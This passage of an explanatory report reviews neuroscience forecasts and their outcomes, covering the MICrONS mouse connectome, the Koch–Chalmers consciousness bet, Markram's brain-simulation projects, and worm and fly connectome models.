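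Few theories of the brain have passed as many tests as the reward prediction error theory of dopamine, though some neuroscientists now argue that a different calculation fits dopamine better. The theory covers only part of learning. The error is a single number indicating whether an outcome was better or worse than expected, so it can't specify which edge or shape a neuron in the visual cortex should detect. The theory also doesn't explain how a monkey recognises the signal that predicts a reward.

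### Studying a chip as if it were a brain

Many neuroscientists thought the main obstacle to finding a general algorithm was a shortage of data. In *Of Toasters and Molecular Ticker Tapes*, Kording (2011) expected new techniques to provide enough data that interpreting it would become the hard part. Six years later, he helped test whether the field's methods were ready to interpret such data.

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied those methods to the MOS 6502, a processor used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. Engineers understand this chip completely, so the results could be checked. Hobbyists had photographed it and mapped the connections between all 3,510 of its transistors, and a simulation based on their map was accurate enough to run old video games. Jonas and Kording used three games, *Donkey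 Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's "behaviours".

First they imitated a lesion study, in which researchers damage part of a brain and see what the animal can no longer do. They disabled each transistor in turn and checked whether each of three games would still start. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of 1,560 stopped all three games. Disabling any of the other 385 stopped only one or two. Those transistors do simple jobs, such as helping to add two numbers, that one game happened to need when it started and another did not. It would therefore be a mistake to call one of them a "*Donkey Kong* transistor", as a neuroscientist might be tempted to do.

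Other methods misled them in similar ways. Some transistors seemed tuned to the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although none of the five shown in the paper was directly related to it. Average activity in different regions of the chip had brain-like rhythms, but these were side effects of the computation. A statistical method for tracing influence found some real connections between parts of the chip and missed others. The most successful analysis picked out the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory, but gave little idea of how the chip processes information.

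Jonas and Kording accept that brains differ from processors in many ways. Their test was also harsh because starting a game uses many functions at once. They thought lesions might have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single arithmetical operation. Still, they had a perfect wiring diagram, a record of every transistor and only one type of component, and neuroscientists have none of these advantages. The study makes it hard to believe that the algorithm will simply emerge once there is enough data, though it doesn't show that more data is useless, since the wiring diagram made the simulation possible.

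### A cubic millimetre of mouse

By then the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), an American intelligence agency, was already paying for a far larger test on real tissue. It had announced the programme, Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks (MICrONS), in January 2015. The programme aimed for "a quantum leap in machine learning", according to Nextgov's *How Reverse-Engineering the Brain Could Help Machines Learn* (2015). IARPA's *Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks (MICrONS)* listed goals that included learning from a single example, sorting unlabelled data into groups and identifying the parts of a scene, "aiming towards human-like proficiency".

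Three teams started work in 2016 with about $100 million and a five-year plan. Scientific American's *The U.S. Government Launches a $100-Million "Apollo Project of the Brain"* (2016) reports that the programme's manager, Jacob Vogelstein, hoped measurements of the cortex would leave programmers with a few choices when they turn a theory of computation into a working program, instead of millions that they mostly guess at. The mathematician David Mumford, who was not involved, was enthusiastic about the recordings but "a little more skeptical" that anyone could transfer the findings to artificial networks.

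Jeff Lichtman of Harvard, a member of one of the teams, told the magazine that no result would be a failure, because "There's no idea" to be wrong about. That description fits an exploratory map, but IARPA had paid for the map because it wanted better algorithms, and the project could fail to produce them.

The main results appeared in *Nature* in April 2025. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste et al., 2025) describes how the team recorded neurons in a mouse while it watched videos, then cut the same piece of its brain into nearly 28,000 slices and photographed them with electron microscopes. The photography took about six months. Software then traced the cells from slice to slice.

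| Aim | Result |
|---|---|
| Record 100,000 neurons | Recordings from about 76,000 |
| Map every neuron and synapse in a cubic millimetre | More than 200,000 cells and 524 million synapses found by software, but only 1,433 neurons with proofread axons |
| Find how the cortex represents, transforms and learns from information | New wiring patterns, and an artificial network that predicts the neurons' responses |
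| Approach human proficiency at learning from one example, grouping data and analysing scenes | Pattern-recognition programs that cope better with noise |

The last result comes from IARPA's *MICrONS*, a later summary of the programme. It also mentions a 2019 demonstration that a program informed by neuroscience could outperform the state of the art, but does not name the task.

In 1979 Crick wrote that it was no use asking for things such as "the exact wiring diagram for a cubic millimetre of brain tissue" and the firing of all its neurons. Bae and colleagues call their map a first draft of what he described, so Crick's pessimism about the data is starting to look mistaken.

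The reconstruction is still a draft. Axons, the long fibres that carry a neuron's output, are thin, and the software often loses track of them. The 1,433 neurons with proofread axons are about 1.7% of the 84,035 that the team has separated from one another. An axon can need 100 to 1,000 corrections, and a full-time proofreader makes 400 to 600 a week. At that rate, correcting the rest by hand would take hundreds to thousands of working years, so the team is counting on better software.

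The scientific findings are real but modest compared with the original aim. One finding is that neurons with similar responses are more likely to connect with each other. Earlier researchers had seen this pattern on a small scale, and *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* (Ding, Fahey and colleagues, 2025) extended it across layers and visual areas. The pattern can help modellers decide which neurons to connect, but it doesn't show what the connected neurons compute.

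The artificial network was trained on recordings from several mice and correctly predicted how neurons would respond to kinds of images it was not trained on, such as moving dots. It is a useful substitute for the animal because researchers can test far more images on it than they could show a mouse. But the network is large, and its own workings also need explaining. In Naddaf's *Biggest Brain Map Ever Shows Mouse Neurons in Stunning Detail* (2025), one scientist still spoke of "big open questions about the mammalian cortex".

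The data are especially unsuited to finding the brain's learning rules, which IARPA had most wanted for its machines. The 2016 plan was to record rodents while they learned visual tasks, but the mouse in the published map watched videos for several days. Researchers then imaged its synapses after it died, so the map can show how strong a connection was at a single moment, but not what had made it stronger or weaker.

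## The 25-year bet on consciousness, 1998–2025

In 1989, Francis Crick objected that real neurons were unlikely to use backpropagation. A year later, he and Christof Koch, a young neuroscientist at the California Institute of Technology, published a plan for explaining consciousness, *Towards a neurobiological theory of consciousness*. They complained that most brain research never mentioned consciousness and announced that "the time is now ripe for an attack" on its neural basis. In 1998, Koch bet a philosopher that researchers would find that neural basis by 2023.

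The plan was to look for the neural correlates of consciousness, meaning the smallest set of brain events that is enough for a particular experience, such as seeing red. Much of what the brain does never reaches awareness. For example, people can recall a grandfather's first name without knowing how they found it. Crick and Koch therefore wanted to know which active neurons accompany experience, where they are, what type they are, and whether they connect or fire in some special way.

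They had practical reasons for optimism. Anatomists had already mapped about two dozen visual areas in the monkey's cortex, and new experiments could separate what an animal saw from what was in front of it. In one, researchers showed a horizontal grating to one of a monkey's eyes and a vertical grating to the other. People shown such a pair see one grating and then the other, switching every second or so, and monkeys trained to report what they see by pressing keys respond in much the same way. Since the gratings never change, a neuron whose firing follows the key presses may be part of a correlate of consciousness. Most neurons in the first visual area did not change their firing with the reported grating, but some did.

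Crick and Koch put off the harder questions, including how to define consciousness and whether two people see the same red. Crick had helped reduce heredity to a few properties of a small set of molecules, and according to New Scientist (2018), he and Koch hoped a similar approach would work for consciousness.

### The 40-hertz hypothesis

When a red ball rolls past, neurons in one visual area respond to its motion and neurons in another to its colour, but nobody had found an area that responds to everything a person sees. The binding problem is how the brain combines these responses so that the person sees one ball. Crick and Koch suggested that attention makes all the neurons responding to an object fire in step, about 40 to 70 times a second. This synchrony would put the object into short-term memory, and the person would become aware of it.

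The best evidence came from recordings of two neurons seven millimetres apart in the visual cortex of cats. When a single long bar moved across the cat's view, the neurons oscillated together at about 50 hertz (cycles a second), but when two shorter bars moved separately, the synchrony was much weaker. Synchrony therefore seemed to mark the parts of a single object. It was much less clear that synchrony made the cat aware of the object, because the researchers had lightly anaesthetised most of the animals. Crick and Koch admitted this problem, though they noted similar oscillations in alert cats. They called their theory "a program for research rather than a detailed model".

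The hypothesis did not last, as researchers recorded similar rhythms during deep anaesthesia, and by 2003 Crick and Koch no longer thought that synchronous firing was enough for consciousness. For a while they also favoured the claustrum, a thin sheet of cells beneath the cortex. In 2014 doctors reported that a woman stared blankly when they stimulated her claustrum, but another patient stayed fully conscious after encephalitis destroyed his, as New Scientist recounts.

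### The terms of the bet

In June 1998, in a bar in Bremen, Germany, after a day of lectures at a conference on consciousness, Koch bet David Chalmers a case of fine wine that someone would find a specific signature of consciousness in the brain within 25 years. Chalmers was known for naming the "hard problem" of explaining why brain activity is accompanied by experience at all. New technologies such as magnetic resonance imaging were advancing rapidly, and Koch later said that 25 years had seemed a "piece of cake", according to ZME Science.

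Both men had forgotten the exact terms by 2017, but Per Snaprud, a journalist who had interviewed Chalmers the morning after the bet, still had the cassette. On it, Chalmers says the signature had to be "a small set of neurons characterised by a small list of intrinsic properties". An intrinsic property might be a neuron's pattern of firing or the genes that control its chemistry. Chalmers thinks they agreed on fewer than ten properties, and adds that "it will be clear in 25 years".

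The tape has only one bettor's memory of the terms, recorded when he had not slept, but most predictions are less well documented. It helped Chalmers when he and Koch argued about the terms in 2018. By then Koch supported a theory that located consciousness in a large region at the back of the cortex, and he suggested that the connections of the neurons there could count as the intrinsic properties. Chalmers replied that connections were a property of a network, not of specific neurons. Koch conceded that a "magical" property inside particular neurons was unlikely, but argued that it is hard to say which properties are intrinsic because genes shape connections.

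Chalmers had the better argument, because if connections count as intrinsic whenever genes influence them, almost any discovery about the cortex could have won Koch the bet.

### Two theories, one experiment

Koch supported integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed. It identifies consciousness with a network's power to influence itself as a whole, measured by a quantity called phi. Phi should be high where specialised parts interact closely, as they do at the back of the cortex, and low in the cerebellum, which has most of the brain's neurons but works in largely independent modules.

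Its main rival was global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT), whose leading advocate is the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene. According to this theory, many brain processes compete, and a person becomes conscious of a piece of information when the brain suddenly amplifies it (called ignition) and broadcasts it widely. The prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, is central to the broadcast.

In March 2018 a small group met in Seattle to plan an adversarial collaboration, in which supporters of rival theories agree beforehand on an experiment and on what would count against each side. Dehaene represented GNWT, and Tononi, Melanie Boly and Koch represented IIT, according to the project's website, ARC-COGITATE. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) published the predictions in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*, four months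 before the team announced its findings.

| Question | GNWT's prediction | IIT's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Where can researchers detect what a person is seeing? | The prefrontal cortex must carry the information | The back of the cortex carries it best, and adding prefrontal signals does not help |
| How long does the activity last? | A burst when the picture appears and another when it disappears, with silence between | As long as the picture is visible |
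| Which areas synchronise? | The prefrontal cortex and areas specialised for the type of picture, briefly | Early visual areas and the specialised areas, for as long as the picture is visible |

*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reported the results in *Nature*. The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like symbols. Each picture appeared for half a second, one second or one and a half seconds, and some were shown from the front and others turned to one side. In each block of trials, participants had to spot two targets, such as a particular face and a particular object. With those targets, letters and symbols were irrelevant to the task, so the researchers could look for brain activity that went with seeing a picture whether or not it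 was relevant to the task.

The team used three recording methods because none was good enough alone. It scanned 120 people with functional magnetic resonance imaging, which locates changes in blood oxygen precisely but responds slowly. Another 102 had magnetoencephalography, which detects the brain's magnetic fields almost instantly but locates their source less precisely. The other 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside their skulls, which are fast and precise but cover only part of the brain. Laboratories with no stake in either theory collected and analysed the data.

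### What went against each theory

To find out where the brain represented a picture, the team trained software to distinguish faces from objects using the electrode recordings. It was right more than 95% of the time with signals from the back of the cortex and about 70% with prefrontal signals, compared with 50% for guessing. Both theories passed that part of the test. But the software could identify which way a face was turned only with signals from the back of the cortex. With magnetoencephalography, accuracy for the prefrontal cortex was 35%, barely above the 33% expected from guessing, and even that signal may have leaked from areas further back. Since participants plainly saw which way the faces pointed, this was a problem for a theory in which the prefrontal cortex broadcasts whatever a person is conscious of.

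GNWT did worst on its prediction that prefrontal activity would burst when a picture appeared and again when it disappeared. The theory predicts the second burst because a person's experience changes when a face gives way to a blank screen, so the workspace should update. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed both bursts. The method was probably sensitive enough to detect them, since many of these electrodes responded when a picture appeared and the same analysis found paired bursts at ten electrodes in visual areas.

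IIT met its agreed criteria on duration, although the evidence was sparse. Only 25 of 657 electrodes at the back of the cortex stayed active for as long as the picture was visible, and information about which way a face was turned faded after half a second. Its prediction of synchrony in gamma rhythms, the fast range that includes Crick and Koch's 40 hertz, failed because the synchrony the team found was brief and mostly slower. The planned analysis didn't find the links GNWT predicted either. An exploratory analysis did find brief links with the prefrontal cortex at about the right time. This is some evidence for GNWT, but weaker than a planned test would provide.

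The defenders of IIT reasonably objected that the electrodes might have missed the synchrony, since only 12 were in the early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. Their suggestion that the synchrony might occur at lower frequencies is less convincing, because they had predicted gamma rhythms and the slower synchrony was also brief. They went too far in claiming that the results supported their view that the back of the cortex is sufficient for consciousness. Every participant had a working prefrontal cortex, so the experiment could not show what happens without one.

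*GNW theoretical framework and the 'Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace'*, a reply in defence of GNWT, points out that the first burst appeared on time, regardless of the task or how long the picture lasted. It adds that participants clearly saw every picture, so the study could not test GNWT's central claim, which is about how conscious and unconscious processing differ. That is true, and it limits how strongly the study could count against the theory. But the team had chosen clear pictures so that nobody could blame a failed prediction on weak signals, and Dehaene had agreed before anyone looked for the second burst that its absence would count against GNWT.

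The comparison tested only supporters' ideas about where and when the brain carries out each theory's mathematical or computational core, not the core itself. *Inside the Big Bet on Consciousness* (Nautilus, 2025) describes this limit as necessary for comparing the two theories at all. Either side can therefore give up its claim about a brain area or rhythm and keep its theory. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026), co-authored by Koch and Tononi, describes a further test in monkeys and mice.

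### Koch concedes

The team first announced its findings at New York University in June 2023, at the event where Koch and Chalmers settled the bet. Scientific American's *A 25-Year-Old Bet about Consciousness Has Finally Been Settled* reports that the two had agreed the evidence must be "clear" for Koch to win. "It's clear that things are not clear," Chalmers said. Koch agreed, left the stage and came back with a case of wine.

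The experiment informed that decision but did not test the bet. Ferrante and colleagues say they were trying to challenge two theories, not to discover the neural correlates of consciousness. If IIT had passed every test, Chalmers could still have objected that a region at the back of the cortex was not a small set of neurons. The mixed results showed that specialists disagreed even about whether to look at the front or the back of the brain, so the answer could not be called "clear".

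This projection was easier to score than most because it had a deadline and an opponent with a reason to hold Koch to it. Taking an even bet also suggests that Koch thought he would probably win, although a case of wine is too small a stake to show much about his confidence. The wording was less precise, since the men never fixed how many neurons make a small set or how many specialists must agree before something is clear. The target also seems to have widened. Scientific American describes it as a clear "neural pattern", without mentioning a small set of neurons or their intrinsic properties, and Koch lost even on those easier terms.

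Koch immediately renewed the bet for another 25 years. If the neural correlate of consciousness becomes clear in 2048, when he will be 91, the delay ratio will be (2048 − 1998) ÷ 25 = 2. As of 2026, the ratio was at least 1.12. Koch again predicted "clarity", so he and Chalmers may argue about the word again.

### Whether a correlate would explain experience

Researchers have found much brain activity that accompanies conscious sight, such as the firing of neurons that tracked the monkeys' key presses, but they have not agreed on a minimal set of activity that is enough for an experience. Francis Fallon and Michael Pitts, who both worked on the *Nature* study, accept in The Transmitter's *Revisiting the neural correlates of consciousness* (2026) that progress has fallen short of optimistic predictions. They blame the assumption that waking experience is a continuous stream. If they are right,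 a picture shown for 1.5 seconds need not produce 1.5 seconds of unbroken experience, and researchers would have to rethink what activity to look for.

Suppose one pattern of firing were a perfect correlate of seeing red, occurring whenever a person saw red and never otherwise. A doctor could use it to check whether a patient who cannot speak is seeing red, but it would not explain why that pattern goes with red and not blue, or why seeing red feels like anything. The comparison with DNA fails because the structure of DNA suggested how cells could copy it, and so helped explain heredity, whereas a list of correlates might contain no such mechanism.

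IIT tries to explain experience directly, starting from its features and working out what a physical system must be like to have them. This leads to some strange conclusions, including that a grid of simple logic gates could be highly conscious. GNWT avoids these conclusions, but the philosopher Ned Block doubts that it explains experience at all. He thinks it may only describe when information becomes available for reasoning and speech. Highfield (2026) reports in *Are grand theories of consciousness a load of cobblers?* that two senior researchers, Melvyn Goodale and Adrian Owen, now argue that such theories have not proved their worth.

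Chalmers told New Scientist in 2018 that a fundamental theory of consciousness would take "100, 200 years". Crick and Koch had been more hopeful in 1990. They suspected that consciousness seemed mysterious partly because people had no experience of machines with such complex, fast-changing and parallel activity, and wrote that much of the mystery might disappear once people could build such machines "and understand their detailed behavior". Large neural networks are arguably machines of this kind, but the people who build them are still a long way from understanding their behavior in detail.

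## Promises to simulate a whole brain, 1986–2026

Henry Markram wanted to simulate the brain on a computer, neuron by neuron, and said in 2009 that it could take as little as ten years. By then biologists had spent more than two decades on a much easier case, a worm with 302 neurons and a published wiring diagram, but nobody had built a computer model that behaved like the worm.

### The worm with 302 neurons

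The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is about a millimetre long, but it crawls towards food, avoids harmful temperatures, remembers which smells came with food, and has sleep-like periods. In 1986 the biologist John White and colleagues published its connectome, a map of its neurons and the connections between them. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) count about 5,000 synapses between neurons, 2,000 connections to muscles and 600 gap junctions, channels that carry current directly from one cell to the next.

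The map took 15 years. White's team sliced and photographed worms much as the MICrONS researchers later did with mouse cortex, but they traced each neuron from print to print with coloured pens because their computer, with only 64 kilobytes of memory, couldn't do the job. They combined slices from five worms, so the map does not represent any single animal.

A map like this might show that neuron A makes ten synapses onto neuron B. It doesn't show whether a signal from A makes B more or less active (the sign of the connection), and it gives only a rough idea of the connection's strength. If the signs of 20 connections are unknown, more than a million different circuits (2^20) fit the same map. The map also leaves out how B responds to its inputs. Most of the worm's neurons seem to vary their voltage gradually instead of firing pulses, and researchers have measured only a few of the ion channels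 that control this.

Another omission is neuromodulators, chemicals that change how neurons respond, sometimes far from the cell that released them. The worm can make more than 300 neuropeptides, which are one kind of neuromodulator. In 2023 Randi and colleagues activated the worm's neurons with light and measured the effect on other neurons across 23,433 pairs. The signals often differed from predictions based on the wiring, partly because some travelled outside the synapses.

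OpenWorm, an open-science project that began in 2011, set out to simulate a whole worm, from ion channels to crawling. Its programmers filled gaps in the measurements with values from other species. The simulated worm can crawl, but when Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed it, its neurons sent commands to its muscles but received no feedback from the body. It could not yet follow a smell or learn. BAAIWorm, a newer Chinese model, includes feedback and moves in a realistic zigzag, but it still reproduces only a small part of what the real animal does.

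David Dalrymple started another worm project in 2011 and wrote that year that he would be extremely surprised if the problem was still open in 2020. It was still open in 2026, so his delay ratio is at least (2026 − 2011) ÷ (2020 − 2011) ≈ 1.7. He was counting on new ways of controlling neurons with light, but recording from them proved harder than he expected. One of the best sets of recordings, from 2023, covers about 150 neurons in the worm's head, measured 1.7 times a second.

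### Markram's ten years

In 1994 Markram became the first scientist to record from two living neurons at once with tiny pipettes, which let him study how synapses strengthen and weaken. According to Scientific American's *Why the Human Brain Project Went Wrong* (2015), he grew frustrated that tens of thousands of neuroscience papers a year added so little to the understanding of the brain. In 2005 he founded the Blue Brain Project in Lausanne, Switzerland, to simulate a small piece of a rat's cortex on an IBM supercomputer.

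In a 2009 TED talk, Henry Markram proposed to simulate the human brain's 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses. "We can do it within 10 years," he told the audience, and he suggested that the model might be conscious. He said he would send a hologram to talk to them after ten years.

Markram did not say how anyone would know that the simulation was a good one, and the number of neurons is a poor test. Later in 2009, the IBM researcher Dharmendra Modha announced a simulation of a cat's brain, and Markram sent IBM an angry letter, according to Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*. IBM's program had roughly as many neurons as a cat's cortex, but they were very simple and nobody had copied their wiring from a cat. Engineers have since run simulations approaching the size of a human brain, so Markram's own projection would not be far off if size were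 enough. But those simulations do not reproduce any person's wiring, and none of them could serve as his talking hologram.

Markram's scientific argument for simulating the brain was stronger than his prediction of when it would happen. In *A Countdown to a Digital Simulation of Every Last Neuron* (Scientific American, 2012), he argued that scientists could build a model of the brain before they fully understood it. The model could combine what they already knew, predict what they didn't, and show them which experiments to do next. The summary printed with the article was more cautious about timing, stating only that digital brains "may be able" to represent the brain's inner workings by 2020.

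His critics replied that copying a computer's hardware atom by atom would reveal little about its software. Jonas and Kording's study of a microprocessor later gave this argument some support.

### A third of a cubic millimetre of rat

Blue Brain's main result appeared in the journal *Cell* in October 2015, the same month that Scientific American criticised Markram for not having published one. It was a digital reconstruction of about 31,000 neurons from the part of a young rat's cortex that handles touch on the hind leg. Markram and his colleagues built it in four stages:

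1. They recorded and stained neurons in slices of real cortex, then sorted them into 55 types by shape and 207 types by shape and electrical behaviour together.
2. They filled a virtual block of about 0.3 cubic millimetres with digital copies, using the proportions they had measured in each layer.
3. They found every place where the branches of two neurons came close enough to touch, and discarded most of these contacts until the numbers matched measurements from real tissue. About 37 million synapses remained.
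4. They gave each synapse a strength and timing. Experimenters had measured only a few of the nearly 2,000 kinds of connection in the block, so the team estimated the rest from general rules.

The wiring was therefore a statistical guess about a typical rat. The team could not check it against a complete map of the same tissue, because nobody had one.

The team tested the model on experiments they had not used to build it. When they raised the simulated calcium level, activity switched from irregular firing to bursts in which most neurons fired together, as it did in slices of real cortex. Some simulated neurons fired in step with their neighbours while others fired mostly independently, as researchers had seen in living animals. These were successes, since nobody had adjusted the model to produce them. But many circuits can produce bursts or synchronised firing, and the model had no body,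 so the team could not test whether its activity would be useful to a rat. It also left out learning, gap junctions and the cells that support neurons. A human brain has about 2.8 million times as many neurons as the simulated block.

### The Human Brain Project

By the time the *Cell* paper appeared, Markram had won funding for a much bigger project and then lost control of it. In January 2013 the European Union chose his Human Brain Project as one of two "flagships", each due to receive about €1 billion over ten years. Its official aims included building research tools and studying brain diseases, but Markram said it would simulate the human brain at the level of individual cells within a decade.

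In 2014 Markram and the two other members of the executive committee cut a large programme on cognitive neuroscience, the study of how the brain produces thought and behaviour, and 18 laboratories left. That July, critics published an open letter to the European Commission attacking the project's management and science. *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer* (Scientific American, 2023) reports more than 150 signatories, whereas the magazine's 2015 article reports more than 800. The smaller number is probably the count at publication and the larger one a later total, since the 2015 article describes the signatures as accumulating.

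Markram asked for mediation. All but two of the 27 scientists on the mediation committee agreed with the critics on nearly every point. They found that Markram and two colleagues controlled the board that distributed the money, that some of the money went to their own projects, and that Markram sat on every board meant to advise him. They also concluded that the project had raised "unrealistic expectations" about understanding the brain and treating its diseases. In February 2015 the board voted to replace the three-man committee with a larger group. The project brought back cognitive neuroscience and shifted from one giant simulation to data, software and computing tools for other researchers.

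The Human Brain Project ended in September 2023, having received €607 million, or 61% of its planned budget. Of this, €406 million came from the EU. The original budget had relied on national governments and other institutions for about $570 million, but few had committed any money by 2015, which probably explains much of the funding shortfall. Even with that shortfall, a project that was on course would have come much closer to simulating a human brain than this one did.

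The Human Brain Project did produce useful work. Its researchers made an atlas with detailed three-dimensional maps of about 200 brain regions and built a model of part of the hippocampus, an area important for memory, with about 5 million neurons. They also combined epilepsy patients' brain scans with mathematical models to help surgeons find where seizures start, and recruited 356 people for a trial of the method. These models are called "digital twins", but they describe the activity of whole brain regions, not individual neurons. The project also created EBRAINS, an online collection of data and simulation tools whose future funding was uncertain when the project closed.

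Yves Frégnac, a French neuroscientist and a member of the project, thought it had never combined its results. "I don't see the brain; I see bits of the brain," he told the magazine. Markram defended the project by saying that "controversy naturally follows" when science takes a new direction, and that some neuroscientists "were not ready to be united under a single vision". This doesn't answer Frégnac's complaint that the project lacked the unity Markram had promised, though Markram may be right that neuroscientists dislike central planning.

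Blue Brain closed at the end of 2024, having missed its deadline for simulating a human brain. Markram moved its models and software to a new non-profit, the Open Brain Institute. Max Schons, who led the 2025 State of Brain Emulation Report, writes on the report's website that Blue Brain produced useful tools and data but that several of its original goals "proved harder to reach than expected".

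### A fly's brain from its wiring

*Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, published by Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues in October 2024, presented the first connectome of an adult fruit fly's whole brain. Software did most of the tracing, and scientists and volunteers corrected it. The map comes from one seven-day-old female and has 139,255 neurons, according to *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila*. *A consensus cell type atlas from multiple connectomes* compared it with an earlier map of part of another fly's brain and found that strong connections were largely the same, but that the number of synapses in a connection was surprisingly variable. The fly in the 2024 map also had almost twice as many of one type of neuron needed for memory.

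Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned this map into a working model with very few additional assumptions. They treated every neuron as the same simple device, a leaky integrate-and-fire unit. Its voltage *v* changes according to

d*v*/d*t* = (*g* − (*v* − *V*₀)) ÷ *T*

where *V*₀ is the resting voltage of −52 millivolts, *g* is the incoming signal and *T* is 20 milliseconds, which determines how slowly the voltage leaks back to rest. When another neuron fires, *g* changes by

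change in *g* = ± (number of synapses) × 0.275 millivolts

with a plus sign if that neuron excites its targets and a minus sign if it inhibits them. Software had estimated the sign for each neuron by identifying its chemical transmitter from the microscope images. The signal then fades within a few milliseconds. If *v* reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and returns to rest.

If a neuron at rest receives one pulse through 100 synapses, the signal *g* jumps by 27.5 millivolts but fades before the voltage *v* can rise as far. *v* rises by only about 4.3 millivolts, less than the 7 needed for the neuron to fire. Two such pulses arriving together raise *v* by about 8.7 millivolts, and the neuron fires.

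Shiu and colleagues took all the numbers from earlier research except the 0.275, which they chose so that activating the fly's sugar-sensing neurons would drive the motor neuron that lifts its proboscis, or feeding tube. That response is therefore not much of a prediction. But it depended on the real wiring, because when they shuffled the strengths of the connections, only 1 of 100 simulations produced it.

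Other correct predictions were less likely to be luck. Biologists had thought that a little-understood group of taste neurons, called Ir94e, attracted flies to low levels of salt. The model predicted that these neurons would discourage feeding, but not enough to stop a fly from extending its proboscis towards very concentrated sugar. Experiments in living flies confirmed both predictions. The model also correctly predicted that only one of two groups of touch-sensitive neurons would strongly activate a neuron involved in grooming the antennae, even though both groups connect directly to it.

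The team also switched on 106 types of neuron in living flies, using light, and compared the results with the model.

| | Proboscis extended | Proboscis did not extend |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted extension | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted no extension | 4 | 91 |

The model's predictions were correct for 101 of the 106 types (95%), but always predicting "no extension" would have been correct for 92 (87%). Across all 164 predictions that the team could check, the model was right 91% of the time, or 84% excluding this experiment. Some of its failures clearly arose because every neuron in the model is silent until something excites it, so inhibiting one has no effect, whereas real neurons are often active already. The model also leaves out neuromodulators, hunger and learning.

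### The "uploaded" fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Shiu is head of engineering, released a video of a virtual fly walking to food, stopping to clean its antennae and then eating. In the announcement, which Human Progress reposted as *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*, Eon said the "emulated brain's own circuit dynamics" drove the fly's behaviour and claimed 95% accuracy for Shiu's model. The figure may come from the proboscis experiment, since it matches the 101 correct answers out of 106.

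Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) soon described the system more modestly. The company's engineers had joined Shiu's brain model to an existing model of the fly's visual system and an existing simulated body, NeuroMechFly. Every 15 milliseconds, the program passes sensory signals from the body to the brain model and reads the activity of a few of its output neurons. For example, one pair of neurons controls turning, and another neuron controls forward speed. The engineers chose by hand how strongly each should affect the body. Separate controllers, already trained to imitate real flies, then convert these signals into leg movements.

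The brain model therefore helped determine when the fly turned, groomed or ate, but not how it walked. Eon Systems called the fly's vision "decorative" because it hardly affected behaviour. The company also warned against taking the demonstration as proof that wiring alone could reproduce everything a fly does. Shiu told The Transmitter in *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that the simulation was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

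### A worm's brain in a fly's body

Two weeks after the announcement, Bing Wen Brunton, John Tuthill and colleagues at the University of Washington replied with a deliberately absurd model. In *The digital sphinx* (2026), they attached the worm's 302-neuron connectome to a simulated fly's body, though the worm has no legs. One artificial neural network converted sensory signals from the fly's body into input for the worm's neurons, and a second translated those neurons' activity into leg movements.

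The researchers kept the worm's wiring fixed and trained only the artificial networks, using deep reinforcement learning. In this method, a program tries variations, receives a score for each and gradually favours those that score well. The score depended on how closely the virtual legs' movements matched recordings of a walking fly. After training, the virtual creature walked like a fly despite having a worm's brain.

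A trained network can produce realistic walking even from an inaccurate brain model. A walking fly usually moves three of its legs together and then the other three. If one neuron in the brain model produces any regular rhythm, *s*, a trained network can produce a crude version of this walk by sending *s* to three legs and −*s* to the other three, even if the neuron has nothing to do with how flies walk. A large trained network can do the same with much messier signals. Realistic walking is therefore about as likely with an inaccurate brain model as with an accurate one, so it is very weak evidence that the model is accurate.

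The researchers suggested that a randomly connected network would have worked as well as the worm's. Reviewers at the journal *eLife* pointed out that the researchers had not tested this. The training may have used circuits that evolved to produce the rhythmic waves worms crawl with, in which case a random network might have done worse. One reviewer also doubted that the method would work so easily for less rhythmic behaviour, such as navigating by sight. Another added that more biological detail would not necessarily bring more understanding, and cited "the failed Blue Brain mega-project" as a lesson.

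The criticism applies somewhat differently to Eon's fly. The Transmitter reports that the company used deep reinforcement learning to join the parts together, but Eon describes hand-chosen links and controllers trained by imitation. In both accounts, a trained component controlled the walking. The criticism does not undermine Shiu's earlier predictions about feeding, because he and his colleagues tested them on living flies and did not train any component to produce the right answers.

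### The missing control

In October 2026 another group, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, ran the kind of comparison the reviewers had wanted, on a fly. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, they used a map that includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. They simulated 172,433 neurons with Shiu's equation and settings and put the network in the NeuroMechFly body without training it. In arenas with walls and 32 sources of odour, the virtual fly reached 95% of the sources. When they rewired the network at random, keeping each neuron's number of connections and their signs, the fly reached 18%.

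This is much better evidence that the wiring matters, but it matters less for steering than the scores suggest, because a hand-written rule did most of the steering. The rule calculated which side the smell was stronger on and turned the fly accordingly. The network's main contribution to this rule was a single number for how attractive the smell was. When the researchers removed the mushroom body, the region that supplies this number, the fly reached no sources in a smaller test arena. When they set the number to a constant by hand, the damaged fly found all three sources every time.

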